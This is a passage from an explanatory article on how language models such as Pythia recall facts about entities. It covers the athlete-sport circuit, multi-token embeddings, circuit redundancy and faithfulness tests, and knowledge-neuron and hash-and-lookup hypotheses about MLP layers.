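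The model needs separate tables for first and last names because a plain sum of embeddings would lose their order. For example, when Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, averaged the embeddings of an entity's tokens and had a model spell out the name, it turned "ITALY" into "YALIT". In Pythia, the attention heads put the first and last names into different parts of the space, so later layers can distinguish Duncan as a first name from Duncan as a surname.

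Removing the layer 1 MLP had already lowered accuracy, and freezing the attention weights lowered it only a little further. The resulting model consists of the two tables, MLP layers 2 to 6 and the probe. It identified the right sport for 86% of a filtered set of athletes with two-token names.

The sum holds little information about the sport that a linear probe can read. When Google DeepMind trained a probe on it, the probe got about 50% of held-out athletes right. A linear probe on a sum can only add a score for "Tim" to a score for "Duncan", so it works best when one of the names is informative by itself. To do better, the MLP layers have to respond to the combination of names.

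More recent work supports this division between moving tokens and combining them. Researchers call this process detokenization, a term that *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) traces to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) studied it by splitting words that Llama 2 7B normally receives as single tokens. The model reconstructed "poor" well from "po" and "or", but did badly with "error" from "err" and "or". They then patched the attention output of layer 1 at "or", copying it from the "poor" run into the "error" run. This closed 53% of the gap between the "error" run and a successful reconstruction of "poor". For pairs of words that shared their first piece but differed in the second, patching attention closed only 1% of the gap, while patching the MLP in the same layer closed 53%. Attention evidently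 brings the earlier piece forward, and the MLP combines it with the later one.

Busigin and Pinter found the same two stages in all twelve models they tested. Three were Pythia models, in which 80% of the gap for two-piece words had closed by layer 3. The order and depth match those of the athlete circuit fairly well.

Athletes' names may still behave differently. The experiments needed a single-token version of each word as a reference for success, and names such as Tim Duncan don't have one. The same attention patch also had far less effect on ordinary pairs of words, closing 6.2% of the gap between "the cat" and "a cat", compared with 50.8% for split words on the same measure. "Tim Duncan" is two whole words, like "the cat", but refers to a single thing, like "poor", and it is unclear which it resembles more inside the model.

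### What each simplification costs

| Version of the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full model on the 1,500 selected athletes | 100% |
| L16H20 probe replaces the computation from layer 16 onwards | 98% |
| Same probe, reading after layer 6 | about 90% |
| Bare name, average attention output from layer 2 on, probe after layer 15 | 94% |
| Same, probe after layer 6 | 85% |
| Average output for MLP layer 1 as well, probe after layer 15 | 90% |
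| Same, probe after layer 6 | 81% |
| Two-token names only, frozen attention weights in layers 0 and 1, probe after layer 6 | 86% |
| Random guessing among three sports | about 33% |

The 86% in the second-to-last row comes from a different set of athletes, so it doesn't mean that freezing the attention weights improved on 81%. Shorter names may be easier for the simplified model.

The simplified model is 85% accurate, getting 225 athletes wrong that Pythia gets right. It keeps a little over three-quarters of the full model's advantage over guessing, using five MLP layers after the name has been assembled. That is impressive for such a drastic cut, but the loss is too large to treat the simplified model as equivalent to Pythia. Including the later MLP layers recovers more than half of the athletes it gets wrong, but leaves fourteen layers of the lookup to explain instead of five.

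### The multi-token embedding hypothesis

From these results, Nanda and colleagues hypothesize that the early layers of language models generally produce multi-token embeddings for known entities. A multi-token embedding is a vector at the last token of an entity's name from which its attributes can be read by linear projection. One direction might indicate that the person plays basketball and another that they play for a team in Chicago. These vectors make up for gaps in the model's embedding table, which has an entry for "Jordan" but none for "Michael Jordan". The model also has to identify which tokens make up the name, two for "Michael Jordan" and three for "Queen Elizabeth II". The researchers expect most of this processing to happen in the first 10–20% of the layers.

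They describe the general version as an extrapolation from athletes. They expect it to apply when a model recognises an entity and recalls something about it, but perhaps not when recall takes several steps of reasoning. The athlete study also tests only one attribute. A probe for sport can't show that Michael Jordan's team or birthplace is available in the same form at the same position.

Morand and colleagues found some evidence from other entities in Pythia models and Microsoft's Phi models. They took the vector at the last token of a name, inserted it into the model without the original sentence, and trained one additional vector to make the model write out the name. The best models reproduced up to 65% of names exactly. The best result for random three-token sequences was 9%, so the models process names differently from random tokens. For many entities, especially rare ones, the model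 still couldn't reproduce the whole name from the last token. When the model could copy from the original sentence, Phi-2's score rose to 93%.

This counts against the idea that the last token contains everything about an entity. It is less of a problem for the multi-token embedding hypothesis, which requires the vector to contain what the model knows about the entity but not how to spell its name. The evidence that it contains this knowledge is stronger. Morand and colleagues trained a linear map on 50 famous landmarks to predict the country each one is in, and it gave the right country for 74% of the landmarks in a test set. Averaging the vectors of all the tokens in a name made the name easier to recover but the country harder to predict. So the last token seems to be a better place to look for facts about an entity than for its full name.

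### Do early layers mainly process nearby tokens?

Athletes' names gave nearly the same result with and without the golf example, which raised the possibility that early layers ignore distant text in general. This claim is stronger than the multi-token embedding hypothesis because it covers every token, including those outside names, and implies that early layers do little except process nearby text.

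To test this, Google DeepMind took passages from the Pile, Pythia's training data. The team recorded the residual stream at a token twice, once with the full passage available and once with only the most recent few tokens. Vectors at different tokens tend to share a large common component, so the team subtracted the average from both vectors. They then compared the two by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles.

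Similarity was highest in the early layers, fell gradually up to about layer 10, and then roughly levelled off. Early layers do concentrate on nearby text, but even after layer 0 the similarity was often below 0.95. The team suggest squaring these numbers to see how much of the vector the two runs share. By that measure, a similarity of 0.9 means they share about 81%, and the other 19% depends on text further back.

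Early vectors barely change under truncation, although the early layers do use neighbouring tokens. When the team removed all the preceding text, similarity was much lower than with a context of five tokens, even after layer 0. The stability under truncation is therefore not simply due to early vectors consisting mostly of the current token's embedding.

Dependence on distant text varied widely between kinds of token. Full stops, commas and line breaks depended on it much more than average, and common words such as "and" and "of" somewhat more. Other tokens made up of letters, including names and pieces of words, depended on it very little. The team guesses that the model has to join a fragment to its neighbours before it can do much else with it. A comma doesn't need this step, and the model may use it to store a summary of the preceding clause.

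The strong claim is therefore only partly true, but the exceptions barely weaken the account of athletes' names. This is because early layers can build multi-token embeddings at names while doing something quite different at commas.

### How much of the model the circuit captures

There is good evidence that Pythia looks up an athlete's sport mainly at the last token of the name. Path patching identified attention heads that read from that token, and the weights of one of those heads were enough to recover the sport there. Almost all of that information remained when the model received only the name, and most of it remained when the team removed attention after layer 1. These results would be hard to explain if the lookup took place mainly at the end of the prompt or depended on the question.

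But the simplified circuit does a narrower job than Pythia. The full model chooses from about 50,000 tokens and must infer from the prompt that the next word should be a sport. The circuit only ranks three sports, and would assign one even to a chemist. The reduction to a sum also covers only two-token names. The team suspected that something similar would work for longer names but didn't pursue it.

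A later test shows how much activity the circuit leaves out. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) kept the connections in the circuit intact and replaced all the others. When the replacements came from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, accuracy fell to 0%, below the 33% expected from guessing. Using average values instead gave a very different result.

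The circuit could work properly and still score zero per cent, because the replacements push the model towards a wrong answer. Suppose the circuit adds 3 points to basketball while everything outside it, taken from a baseball player's prompt, adds 5 points to baseball. Baseball then wins. Miller and colleagues accept that their result doesn't contradict the original study, which set out to locate the lookup, not to list every component involved. They also had to decide which connections belonged to the circuit, because the study had left the exact set "somewhat ambiguous", according to the documentation of auto_circuit.

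The result means that connections outside the circuit carry enough information about the sport to override the circuit's output. Some of that information may come from the same lookup, amplified by later layers, and some from a separate one. The accuracy figures show that early MLP layers at the name's last token are enough to recover most athletes' sports, but Pythia may also have other ways to reach the same answer.

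## Checking whether the circuit is the only one

An accurate circuit may not be the only one that works. Suppose two of Pythia's MLP layers each add 3 points to the logit of "basketball", while "baseball" always gets 1. A circuit that keeps either layer alone gives the right answer. A researcher who finds one of these circuits and measures 100% accuracy can't tell from that result that the other exists.

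A stricter measure would give a hint that another circuit exists. The full model in this example has a logit difference of 5 and each one-layer circuit has a difference of 2, so each circuit recovers only 40% of the full model's preference.

### Many circuits for one task

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for circuits that can do Wang and colleagues' name task, in which the model must choose, for example, "Mary" over "John". They looked for a small set of connections that still picks the right name when every other connection is set to zero. After finding one set, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and both picked the right name every time, but they shared only 96 connections. Across twenty such runs, the circuits had 11 connections in common.

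Their explanation relies mostly on counting. A model's final scores are roughly a sum of contributions from many connections. There are about 848 million ways to choose ten contributions out of forty, so many choices will have nearly the same total. In a task with two possible answers, small differences in the total also don't matter as long as the right name still scores higher.

A stricter criterion for success makes the circuits found in different runs more alike, but still doesn't lead to a single circuit. With another search method, circuits that only had to pick the right name shared as little as 6.4% of their combined connections from one run to the next. When the circuits had to match the full model's probabilities for every token, the lowest overlap rose to 34%.

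Chen and colleagues argue that these circuits are all active when the model runs normally. Their main test doesn't establish that, because it runs each circuit with everything else set to zero. It shows that each circuit can do the task alone, but the intact model could still rely mainly on one of them. Their main results also concern names, grammar and code documentation, not factual recall.

### Two routes to one fact

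*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) contains the most direct test on factual recall. They studied LLaMA 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers). For each model, they took 2,000 prompts it answered correctly from CounterFact, the collection of factual prompts that Meng and colleagues built. For each prompt, they looked for a minimal set of layers that has to process the entity's name before the model can give the right answer.

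One of their prompts is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the model should complete with "German". They first look for the earliest layer after which the model no longer needs to process the name. To do this, they save the vectors at the tokens of "Angela Merkel" after some layer and hold them at those values in every later layer, an operation they call lock. The rest of the prompt runs as usual, so the final token can still read from the name. If the model still answers "German", it didn't need the later layers' processing of the name. In their illustration, the earliest layer at which lock preserves the answer is layer 9.

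The model may not need every layer up to that point either. An operation called isolate tests whether the model can skip some of them. It uses a second prompt with a different answer, "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is". To test a path through layers 4 and 8 alone, the researchers feed Merkel's embeddings straight into layer 4 and that layer's output straight into layer 8. In the skipped layers, they fill the name's positions with activations from the Gates prompt, so any later token that reads from those positions gets information about the wrong person. If the model still answers "German", it doesn't need the skipped layers.

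The search for a path is greedy. It takes the longest jump available at each step and never backtracks. In the illustration, feeding the embeddings straight into layer 5 makes the model answer "English", but feeding them into layer 4 preserves "German". The search keeps layer 4, and the longest jump from there leads to layer 8. It stops when locking the latest output gives the right answer.

To find alternative paths, they removed the limit set by the lock test so the search could jump into deeper layers. They also joined the beginning of a main path to the end of an alternative one and tested whether the hybrid worked.

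| Result | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of main path, counting the embeddings as one step | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Average layer where main path ends | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| Main paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Prompts with a different, alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average length of alternative path | 9.47 | 10.47 |
| Average layer where alternative path ends | 13.93 | 18.06 |
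| Prompts with at least one working hybrid | 35.4% | 32.8% |

The main paths fit the earlier picture of recall fairly well. They end early in the network, at about the depth where the sport becomes readable in Pythia, and usually involve several layers. The term "non-contiguous" in the paper's title describes recall in Qwen much better than in LLaMA, where two-thirds of the main paths skip no layers and the average path skips only 0.7.

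The alternative paths are harder to reconcile with the idea that a fact is stored in one place. For about four prompts in five, a different, usually deeper set of layers could also process the name in a way that produced the right answer. Hochman and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why researchers can sometimes edit a fact at layers other than those where it seems to be stored.

Further tests suggest that the model does not always build one complete vector and then read from it. When the researchers let a main path finish and then replaced the name's vectors in later layers with those of the other person, the model stopped giving the right answer more than 99% of the time, so it needs the result of the path. But when they supplied only that result to the later layers and used the other person's activations everywhere before it, LLaMA still failed on 44.5% of prompts and Qwen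 on 56.05%. In those cases, later tokens apparently also need information from the name at earlier steps of the path. In about 15% of all paths, they need it as early as layer 0, where the model has hardly begun to process the name.

The team also checked whether each model could write out an entity's full name from the vectors along a path. LLaMA could do this for only 12.9% of its main paths, and Qwen for only 9.1%. This agrees with Morand and colleagues' results for names in Pythia and Phi models.

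The method treats each layer as one unit, so it can't separate the effects of attention and the MLP. It also groups all the tokens of a name together, so it can't show that the last token matters most. The researchers selected prompts only by whether the model answered correctly, so some answers are probably guesses, which might need fewer layers than recall.

### Whether the model uses its backups

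Hochman and colleagues acknowledge two larger limitations. A greedy search can miss paths, and they ran it with only two upper limits, so there may be many more alternatives than they found. They also don't know whether the models use the deeper paths in normal operation. These paths might be leftovers from training that work only when a researcher forces information through them.

There is some reason to suspect the latter. An alternative path can start by feeding a name's raw embeddings into a late layer, which normally receives vectors that many earlier layers have changed. The location of these paths also depends on the test. In another version, the researchers filled the skipped layers with Merkel's most recent vectors on the path instead of Gates's activations. The main paths ended at almost the same layers as before, but LLaMA's alternative paths ended at layer 17.73 on average instead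 of 13.93, so the main paths are the firmer result.

Other evidence shows that models can partly recover when a researcher damages them during recall. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) tested a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on CounterFact, which includes prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". After the researchers replaced the output of one attention layer, a later attention layer contributed more to the right answer than it had in the intact model. Some late MLP layers, which normally lowered the score of the top answer, lowered it less after the replacement.

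A model can appear to recover from the removal of a component even when no backup takes over. Suppose a component adds 5 points to the right answer's score, and a later component always subtracts 40% of whatever the first one adds. Together they add 5 − 2 = 3 points. Removing the first component also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by 3 points instead of 5. The model seems to have repaired 2 points of damage, although it has no second copy of the fact.

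*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) reports this pattern in four models that judged whether factual statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the preference for the right verdict. The researchers weakened the signal from these neurons in steps and then reversed it, measuring how later units responded at each step. The responses followed nearly straight lines, whereas a backup that switches on should do little until the signal falls far enough, then jump. Of 81 later units, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those either opposed the signal in the intact model or, because of the signal, supported it less strongly.

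The ratio of 52 to 68 probably doesn't apply to models in general, because the team chose units that write words related to truth and falsehood. The task also isn't strictly factual recall, since the model judges a statement that already contains the attribute. But the result is a good reason not to infer that a model stores a second copy of a fact just because it recovers after an ablation.

### Whether the circuit works on other prompts

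A circuit can be accurate on the prompts used to find it and fail on others that seem to pose the same task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* tested this with 32 variants of four tasks: picking a name, tracking which object is in which box, adding numbers, and continuing a repeated sequence. None of the tasks involves factual recall. For each variant, the researchers traced a circuit on 600 prompts, then measured its faithfulness on 200 prompts from another variant of the same task. They counted a failure only when faithfulness dropped by more than chance variation would explain.

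A comparison of 136 pairs of task variants across three models found that each circuit worked on the other's variant in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. For example, a circuit in Qwen2.5-7B for naming the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts but only 0.27 when the model had to name the eighth. One-way transfer is ambiguous, because one mechanism may contain the other or the two may only partly overlap. The 7 pairs with no transfer in either direction are better evidence of separate mechanisms.

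A circuit can have high faithfulness even when it mixes parts of two mechanisms. When the researchers traced one circuit on equal numbers of addition and object-tracking prompts, it scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on object tracking. The circuit traced on addition alone scored −0.17 on object tracking, so the combined circuit evidently contained parts of both mechanisms.

Two circuits can also look different and do the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) traced 75 circuits for a copying task in five Pythia models, using words of different frequencies. Circuits for rare words had more connections, but connections that appeared only in the circuit for one frequency also helped with words of other frequencies, which suggests that the models don't copy rare words differently. In all but the smallest model, the connections common to most frequencies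 recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. When applied to small transformers that used different components for two rules, the same tests detected the difference. Transfer to other prompts is therefore better evidence about mechanisms than a count of shared connections, although both can miss differences inside a component.

Some circuits do carry over well. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle, 2026) studies how four models choose between a person and a thing to complete sentences such as "The bridge was inspected by the". Circuits from three different samples of prompts overlapped by 80–100%. On sentences from another dataset, the circuits' accuracy was 70–95% in three models but only 33% in Qwen 3 4B. With the original sentences but names instead of common nouns as the possible answers, accuracy was 69–89%. When both the sentences and the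 answers changed, it fell to 5–52%, although the full models still scored 84–94%.

This task is about meaning, not stored facts, but the same pattern may hold for recall. A circuit for athletes' sports might still work with a new question or a new set of answers, but fail when both change.

Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, found similar limits when studying arithmetic addition. Sun traced 64 circuits in Gemma-2-2B, one for each pair of number lengths from one to eight digits, and compared how important the model's connections were in each circuit, using rankings. At a correlation threshold of 0.6, the circuits formed about five groups, such as one for numbers of equal length and one for sums with a longer first number. Circuits in the same group shared many components. At a threshold of 0.4, all 64 circuits formed a single group, so the number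 of mechanisms depended partly on how much similarity Sun required.

Sun's study also includes a task similar to the one in the athlete study, in which models judge sentences such as "Santi Cazorla scored a touchdown". Cazorla played soccer, so the correct answer is "false". The model has to recall the player's sport to judge the sentence, but it doesn't have to name the sport. When Sun divided these sentences into five random groups, the groups' circuits were more similar if the models reasoned step by step before answering. But random groups contain much the same mix of sentences, so this mostly measures how much a circuit varies from sample to sample. It doesn't show that the circuit would work on a different kind of question.

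### Whether the circuit is specific to the task

We may still learn little about a task from a circuit that works on every prompt if the model needs the same parts for everything. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested for this in five models and six tasks, including addition, logic and multiple-choice science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they estimated which 10% of the model's units mattered most. They defined the task's circuit as the units that were in this top 10% for at least half of the prompts.

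Consistency here is the share of a typical prompt's important units that belonged to the task's circuit. The median was 88.6% when the units were attention heads and whole MLP layers, but 3.9% when they were individual neurons in the MLP layers.

Specificity showed the opposite pattern. The researchers set a task's circuit to zero, measured how much accuracy on that task fell, and compared this with the average drop from removing the other tasks' circuits. Removing the task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more for circuits of heads and whole MLP layers, but by 29.4 points more for circuits of neurons. A second way of estimating importance gave gaps of 5.4 and 26.8 points, so the contrast doesn't depend on one method. However, the two methods found largely different circuits. Their circuits for the same task overlapped by just 23%, while the first method's circuits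 for different tasks overlapped by 56%.

None of the six tasks tests factual recall the way the athlete study does. The science questions come closest because they require some scientific knowledge, but their possible answers appear in the prompt. Still, the result is relevant to any recall circuit made of whole MLP layers. Removing MLP layers 2 to 6 from Pythia might ruin its answers about athletes simply because the model needs those layers to process almost any text. To rule that out, a researcher would have to show that the same removal does much less damage to tasks that don't require facts about people. A circuit made of individual neurons might pass that test more easily, but Li and Subramani's results suggest that those neurons could differ greatly from one athlete to the next.

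### Checks to ask for

The first check is whether the circuit works on held-out prompts, which the researchers didn't use to find it. For athletes, these prompts should cover new people, not just new sentences about the same ones. Separate results for each group are more useful than one average, because an average of 80% could hide scores of 95% on baseball players and 65% on basketball players. It also helps to trace the circuit again from several samples, as Punzo and colleagues did, since a circuit that changes completely each time is hard to interpret.

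Held-out prompts often share one template, so a good test also rephrases the question. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), a study of 31 models, found that when the prompt contradicted a memorised answer, phrasing alone could change how often a model gave the memorised answer by up to 95 percentage points. A circuit found with one phrasing may therefore show how the model recalls an answer, while another phrasing leads the same model to copy one from the prompt.

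Researchers can either run the old circuit on the new wording or trace a new circuit and compare the two. Even two samples with identical wording give somewhat different circuits, so the overlap between those circuits serves as a baseline. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports this overlap for models that rate text. In one case, circuits from two halves of the original data shared 65–70% of their connections, and random circuits shared less than 5%. Circuits from reworded instructions shared 74.9% with the originals, so the new wording apparently changed the circuit no more than a new sample did.

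The contrasting prompt limits what patching can find, so it deserves as much attention as the wording. *Query Circuits* (2025) describes a benchmark in which the contrasting prompts changed the labels on multiple-choice options from letters to numbers. The resulting circuits mainly matched labels and contained little of the factual retrieval the questions seemed to test.

A circuit should also clearly outperform random circuits of the same size. The random circuits should contain the same mix of parts, since comparing five MLP layers with five attention heads would make the test too easy. For Pythia, a researcher could compare layers 2 to 6 with other sets of five MLP layers. A good circuit may also outperform much larger random ones. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) found a circuit for the name task with 0.4% of the model's nodes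 that was more faithful than at least 80% of random circuits, even when those contained around 60% of the model.

The last check is a deliberate search for alternatives, because a circuit can outperform random circuits without being unique. Punzo and colleagues found no strong replacement after removing their circuit from the model and searching again, but Chen and colleagues easily found replacements by penalising overlap between circuits. The two teams studied different tasks and used different criteria for success, so a failed search is stronger evidence of uniqueness when the researchers report how they searched and what would have counted as a second circuit.

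If the search finds another circuit, researchers still need to test whether the intact model uses it. They can weaken each circuit slightly in an otherwise normal run and measure the change in the answer's logit. If weakening the first circuit lowers the logit by 1.0 and weakening the second leaves it unchanged, the model probably relies on the first for that prompt, even though either circuit could produce the answer alone.

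## Testing explanations of how the MLP layers look up a fact

The circuit in Pythia 2.8B looks up an athlete's sport in MLP layers 2 to 6, at the last token of the name. Knowing this doesn't explain what the roughly 50,000 neurons in those layers do. Earlier research had suggested that an MLP layer works like a table of stored entries, and that a handful of neurons hold each fact.

### Key-value memories and knowledge neurons

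Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, looked for such entries in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia. They wrote the formula for an MLP layer (also known as a feed-forward layer), without its constants, as

FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

This is the formula from the introduction in different notation, with x as the input vector and f as the nonlinear function. Each row of K, called a key, holds one neuron's input weights, and the matching row of V, called a value, is that neuron's output vector. Any MLP layer fits this formula, so calling the layer a memory is informative only if the keys and values hold recognisable content.

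The keys responded to patterns that people could recognize. For each of 160 randomly chosen neurons, the researchers collected the 25 sentence fragments that activated it most and asked graduate students to look for patterns shared by at least three of them. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and the patterns covered 65–80% of the fragments. In lower layers, the patterns were mostly about wording, such as fragments ending in "substitutes". In upper layers, more of them were about meaning, such as fragments about television shows.

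The evidence about values was weaker. If a neuron stores a pattern together with what follows it, its value should give the highest score to the token that followed the fragment that activated it most. This almost never happened in layers 1 to 10, and the rate reached only 3.5% in the upper layers, compared with 0.0004% for random guessing. A typical input also activated 10–50% of a layer's neurons, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's highest-scoring token was not the highest-scoring token of any single neuron. So even if MLP layers are memories, they usually combine many entries to make a prediction.

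Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, made a bolder claim, that a few "knowledge neurons" express each fact. They studied BERT, an older model that fills in blanks in sentences such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". They scored each neuron by raising its activation from zero to its normal value, w, and adding up the effect on P, the probability of the right answer:

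Attr = w ∫₀¹ P′(αw) dα = P(w) − P(0)

P′ is the rate at which the probability changes with the neuron's activation, and α runs from 0 to 1. When only one neuron varies, the integral equals the drop in probability from setting that neuron to zero. A neuron that raises the probability of "Dublin" from 42% to 50% therefore scores 0.08.

"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" defines a fact's knowledge neurons as those that score highly across several phrasings of the fact, an average of 4.13 neurons per fact. Setting these to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29.03% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31.17%. Changing neurons chosen for being very active had almost no effect. Two facts with different relations shared only 0.09 knowledge neurons on average.

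These results show that some neurons matter much more than others for a given fact, but the small number per fact is partly due to the method. The researchers adjusted their threshold until each relation averaged between two and five neurons per fact. Removing those neurons left most of the correct answer's probability in place, so other parts of the model must contribute substantially. The researchers also examined only neurons at the blank, where BERT produces its answer, and found most of the important ones in the top layers. These neurons may express a fact that the model has already looked up elsewhere.

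Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, used the same method on grammar. They found one BERT neuron for singular words ("this", "that") and another for plural ones ("these", "those"). Silencing the plural neuron also made "scattered" less likely, a word that isn't plural but tends to come before plural nouns. In the grammar tests, silencing neurons like these changed which word the model preferred in at most 5.2% of cases. They call the idea that neurons store knowledge "at best, an oversimplification" and argue that neurons store patterns of word use, though this is partly a dispute about what counts as knowledge. More usefully, they point out that the method also identifies a few influential neurons for things that aren't facts, so finding some for a fact is weak evidence that the fact is stored there.

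### Why one linear score is not enough

The neuron-by-neuron explanation is harder to defend for the athlete lookup. The vector entering layer 2 of the simplified circuit is the sum of two parts, one for each name, so a neuron there can only score each name separately and add the two scores before applying its nonlinear function.

Suppose a neuron gives "Michael" 0.6, "Jordan" 0.7, "Tim" 0.4 and "Duncan" 0.8, and fires when the total is above 1. Michael Jordan scores 1.3 and Tim Duncan scores 1.2, so the neuron fires for both basketball players. But Michael Duncan scores 1.4 and Tim Jordan scores 1.1, so it fires for them too. Choosing different weights doesn't solve the problem, because the two pairs contain the same four names:

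s(Michael Jordan) + s(Tim Duncan) = s(Michael Duncan) + s(Tim Jordan)

If both players score above 1, the left side is above 2. The right side must be above 2 as well, so at least one of the mismatched names scores above 1.

A cut-off after the sum lets a neuron respond to Michael Jordan but not to Michael Smith or Keith Jordan. However, one neuron still can't respond to both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan without also responding to Michael Duncan or Tim Jordan. A separate neuron for each athlete would avoid this, but it would use far more weights than the fact needs. A neuron in Pythia 2.8B has about 5,000 weights, and recording which of three sports someone plays takes less than two bits. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) cites several studies in which the number of facts that trained models store grows with their size at the best rate theory allows. Models could hardly achieve that if every fact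 had its own neuron.

The model could instead use many neurons whose errors cancel out, or spread the lookup over more than one layer. Google DeepMind turned each option into a hypothesis about layers 2 to 6. The team didn't expect either hypothesis to be exactly true, but stated both in a strong form so that experiments could prove them wrong.

### Two hypotheses about the lookup

In single-step detokenization, each neuron reads the names directly, computes an AND on them, and adds what the model knows about the person. Every neuron covers a set of athletes, and every athlete activates several neurons. For example, suppose Michael Jordan activates three neurons. He shares one with Tim Duncan, one with the baseball player George Brett and one with the football player Tom Brady. Each neuron adds 1 point to the sport of each athlete it covers:

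| Neuron covers | Basketball | Baseball | Football |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan and Duncan | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Jordan and Brett | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Jordan and Brady | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total for Michael Jordan | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The right answers add up, while the errors spread across the other sports. "Michael Duncan" still activates the neuron for Jordan and Duncan, but not the other two neurons, so the name gets only 2 points for basketball.

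Under this hypothesis, a single wide layer could replace layers 2 to 6, so these five layers should not depend on each other's output. The same neurons should matter for every fact about an athlete, since recognising the name is the same task each time. The neurons that write the sport should also be the ones that combine the athlete's first and last names.

Under the hash and lookup explanation, the model looks up a fact in two stages. A hash function turns an input into something that looks random but is always the same for that input. The early layers would do this to names, giving each one a vector nearly at right angles to all the others, including those that share a token with it. Later layers would then map these vectors to sports. Once "Michael Jordan", "Tim Duncan", "Michael Duncan" and "Tim Jordan" each have their own direction, one neuron can have a weight of 1 on the first two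 and 0 on the others. It could not do this by adding scores for the separate names.

The strong version of the hash-and-lookup explanation implies that the hashing layers contain no knowledge about people and the later layers contain all of it. A linear probe for a person's sport should then do no better than chance during hashing and improve sharply when the lookup begins. The early layers should process famous and invented names the same way, and names that share a token should stop having similar representations. The model could use different neurons for different facts about Michael Jordan, such as one for basketball players and another for people who play for a Chicago team.

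### Whether the neurons work independently

To test whether the five MLP layers work in parallel, Google DeepMind cut the connections between them one pair at a time. The team replaced the earlier layer's input to the later layer with its average value, but didn't change what the earlier layer passed to the attention heads that extract the sport. Performance dropped significantly, especially when the earlier layer was layer 2. The drop was clearest in the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the right answer. Accuracy changed less because a damaged model can assign the right sport a lower probability and still rank it first.

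So the layers do depend on each other, but perhaps in a trivial way. Imagine that layer 2 always doubles the strength of the last name. A neuron in layer 3 could compute an AND by adding 1 for "Michael" and 2 for "Jordan", then subtracting 2.5, which leaves 0.5. Without the doubling, the total is −0.5 and the neuron does not activate. Cutting the connection between the two layers would damage this model, even though every important neuron reads the names almost directly.

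The team next looked at several facts about the same person. They used Michael Jordan, because collecting other facts about many athletes was difficult. Google DeepMind found nine facts about him that Pythia knew:

- his sport, league and team
- his shirt number
- the state where he went to college
- the year he entered the NBA
- an Olympic year in which he represented the US
- a film he starred in
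- the team he owned

They replaced the activation of each neuron in layers 2 to 6 with its average, one neuron at a time, and recorded how the probability of each answer changed. If the same neurons supply all nine facts, a neuron that matters a lot for one fact should matter a lot for the others.

The correlations were very low, except for a moderate one between the NBA draft (1984) and the Olympics (1992), possibly because both answers are years. Even if some neurons recognise "Michael Jordan", each seems to supply only some of the facts about him. The result comes from a single athlete, and other components may compensate when one neuron changes, which would make a relationship harder to detect. But the team also saw no relationship in the underlying scatter plots.

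The last of these tests asked which neurons compute the AND. The team defined a measure called the non-linear excess. Let A mean that the first name is Michael and B that the last name is Jordan. The excess of a neuron is

E(A and B) − E(not A and B) − E(A and not B) + E(not A and not B)

where E is the neuron's average activation over names of that kind. To calculate it, the team paired about 100 first names with about 100 last names. If a neuron just adds a score for each name, everything cancels and the excess is zero. A neuron that computes an AND has an excess of 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, and one that fires for either name has 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1.

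Comparing the excess before and after a neuron's nonlinear function shows whether the neuron created the AND. The toy neuron from the introduction scores 0.5 for Michael Jordan, −0.5 when only one name matches and −1.5 when neither does, so its excess is 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 − 1.5 = 0. The nonlinear function then sets the negative scores to zero, which raises the excess to 0.5, and the comparison attributes all of that increase to the neuron. If a neuron passes on an AND from an earlier layer unchanged, the excess is the same before and after, so the comparison attributes none of it to that neuron.

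For each athlete, the team added up the excess that neurons created themselves, weighting each neuron by its output's direct effect on the sport read by L16H20, the most important extraction head. The median ratio of this sum to the total excess in the sport score was about 23%. Single-step detokenization predicts a ratio near 100%, so most of the AND seems to reach the head through neurons whose inputs already contained it.

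This result also closes much of the loophole in the test of connections between layers, because doubling a last name is a linear operation, so it has zero excess and can't account for the missing 77%. The measure has its own problems, since it relies on differences between differences and the team had to decide which neurons to exclude and how to treat negative values. They report that other reasonable choices gave similar results, none close to 100%, but they don't want to rely heavily on such a complicated experiment.

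Each of the three tests leaves some room for doubt, but they have different weaknesses and all give evidence against single-step detokenization. That explanation is very probably false for this lookup, at least as a complete account.

### Whether early layers scramble the name

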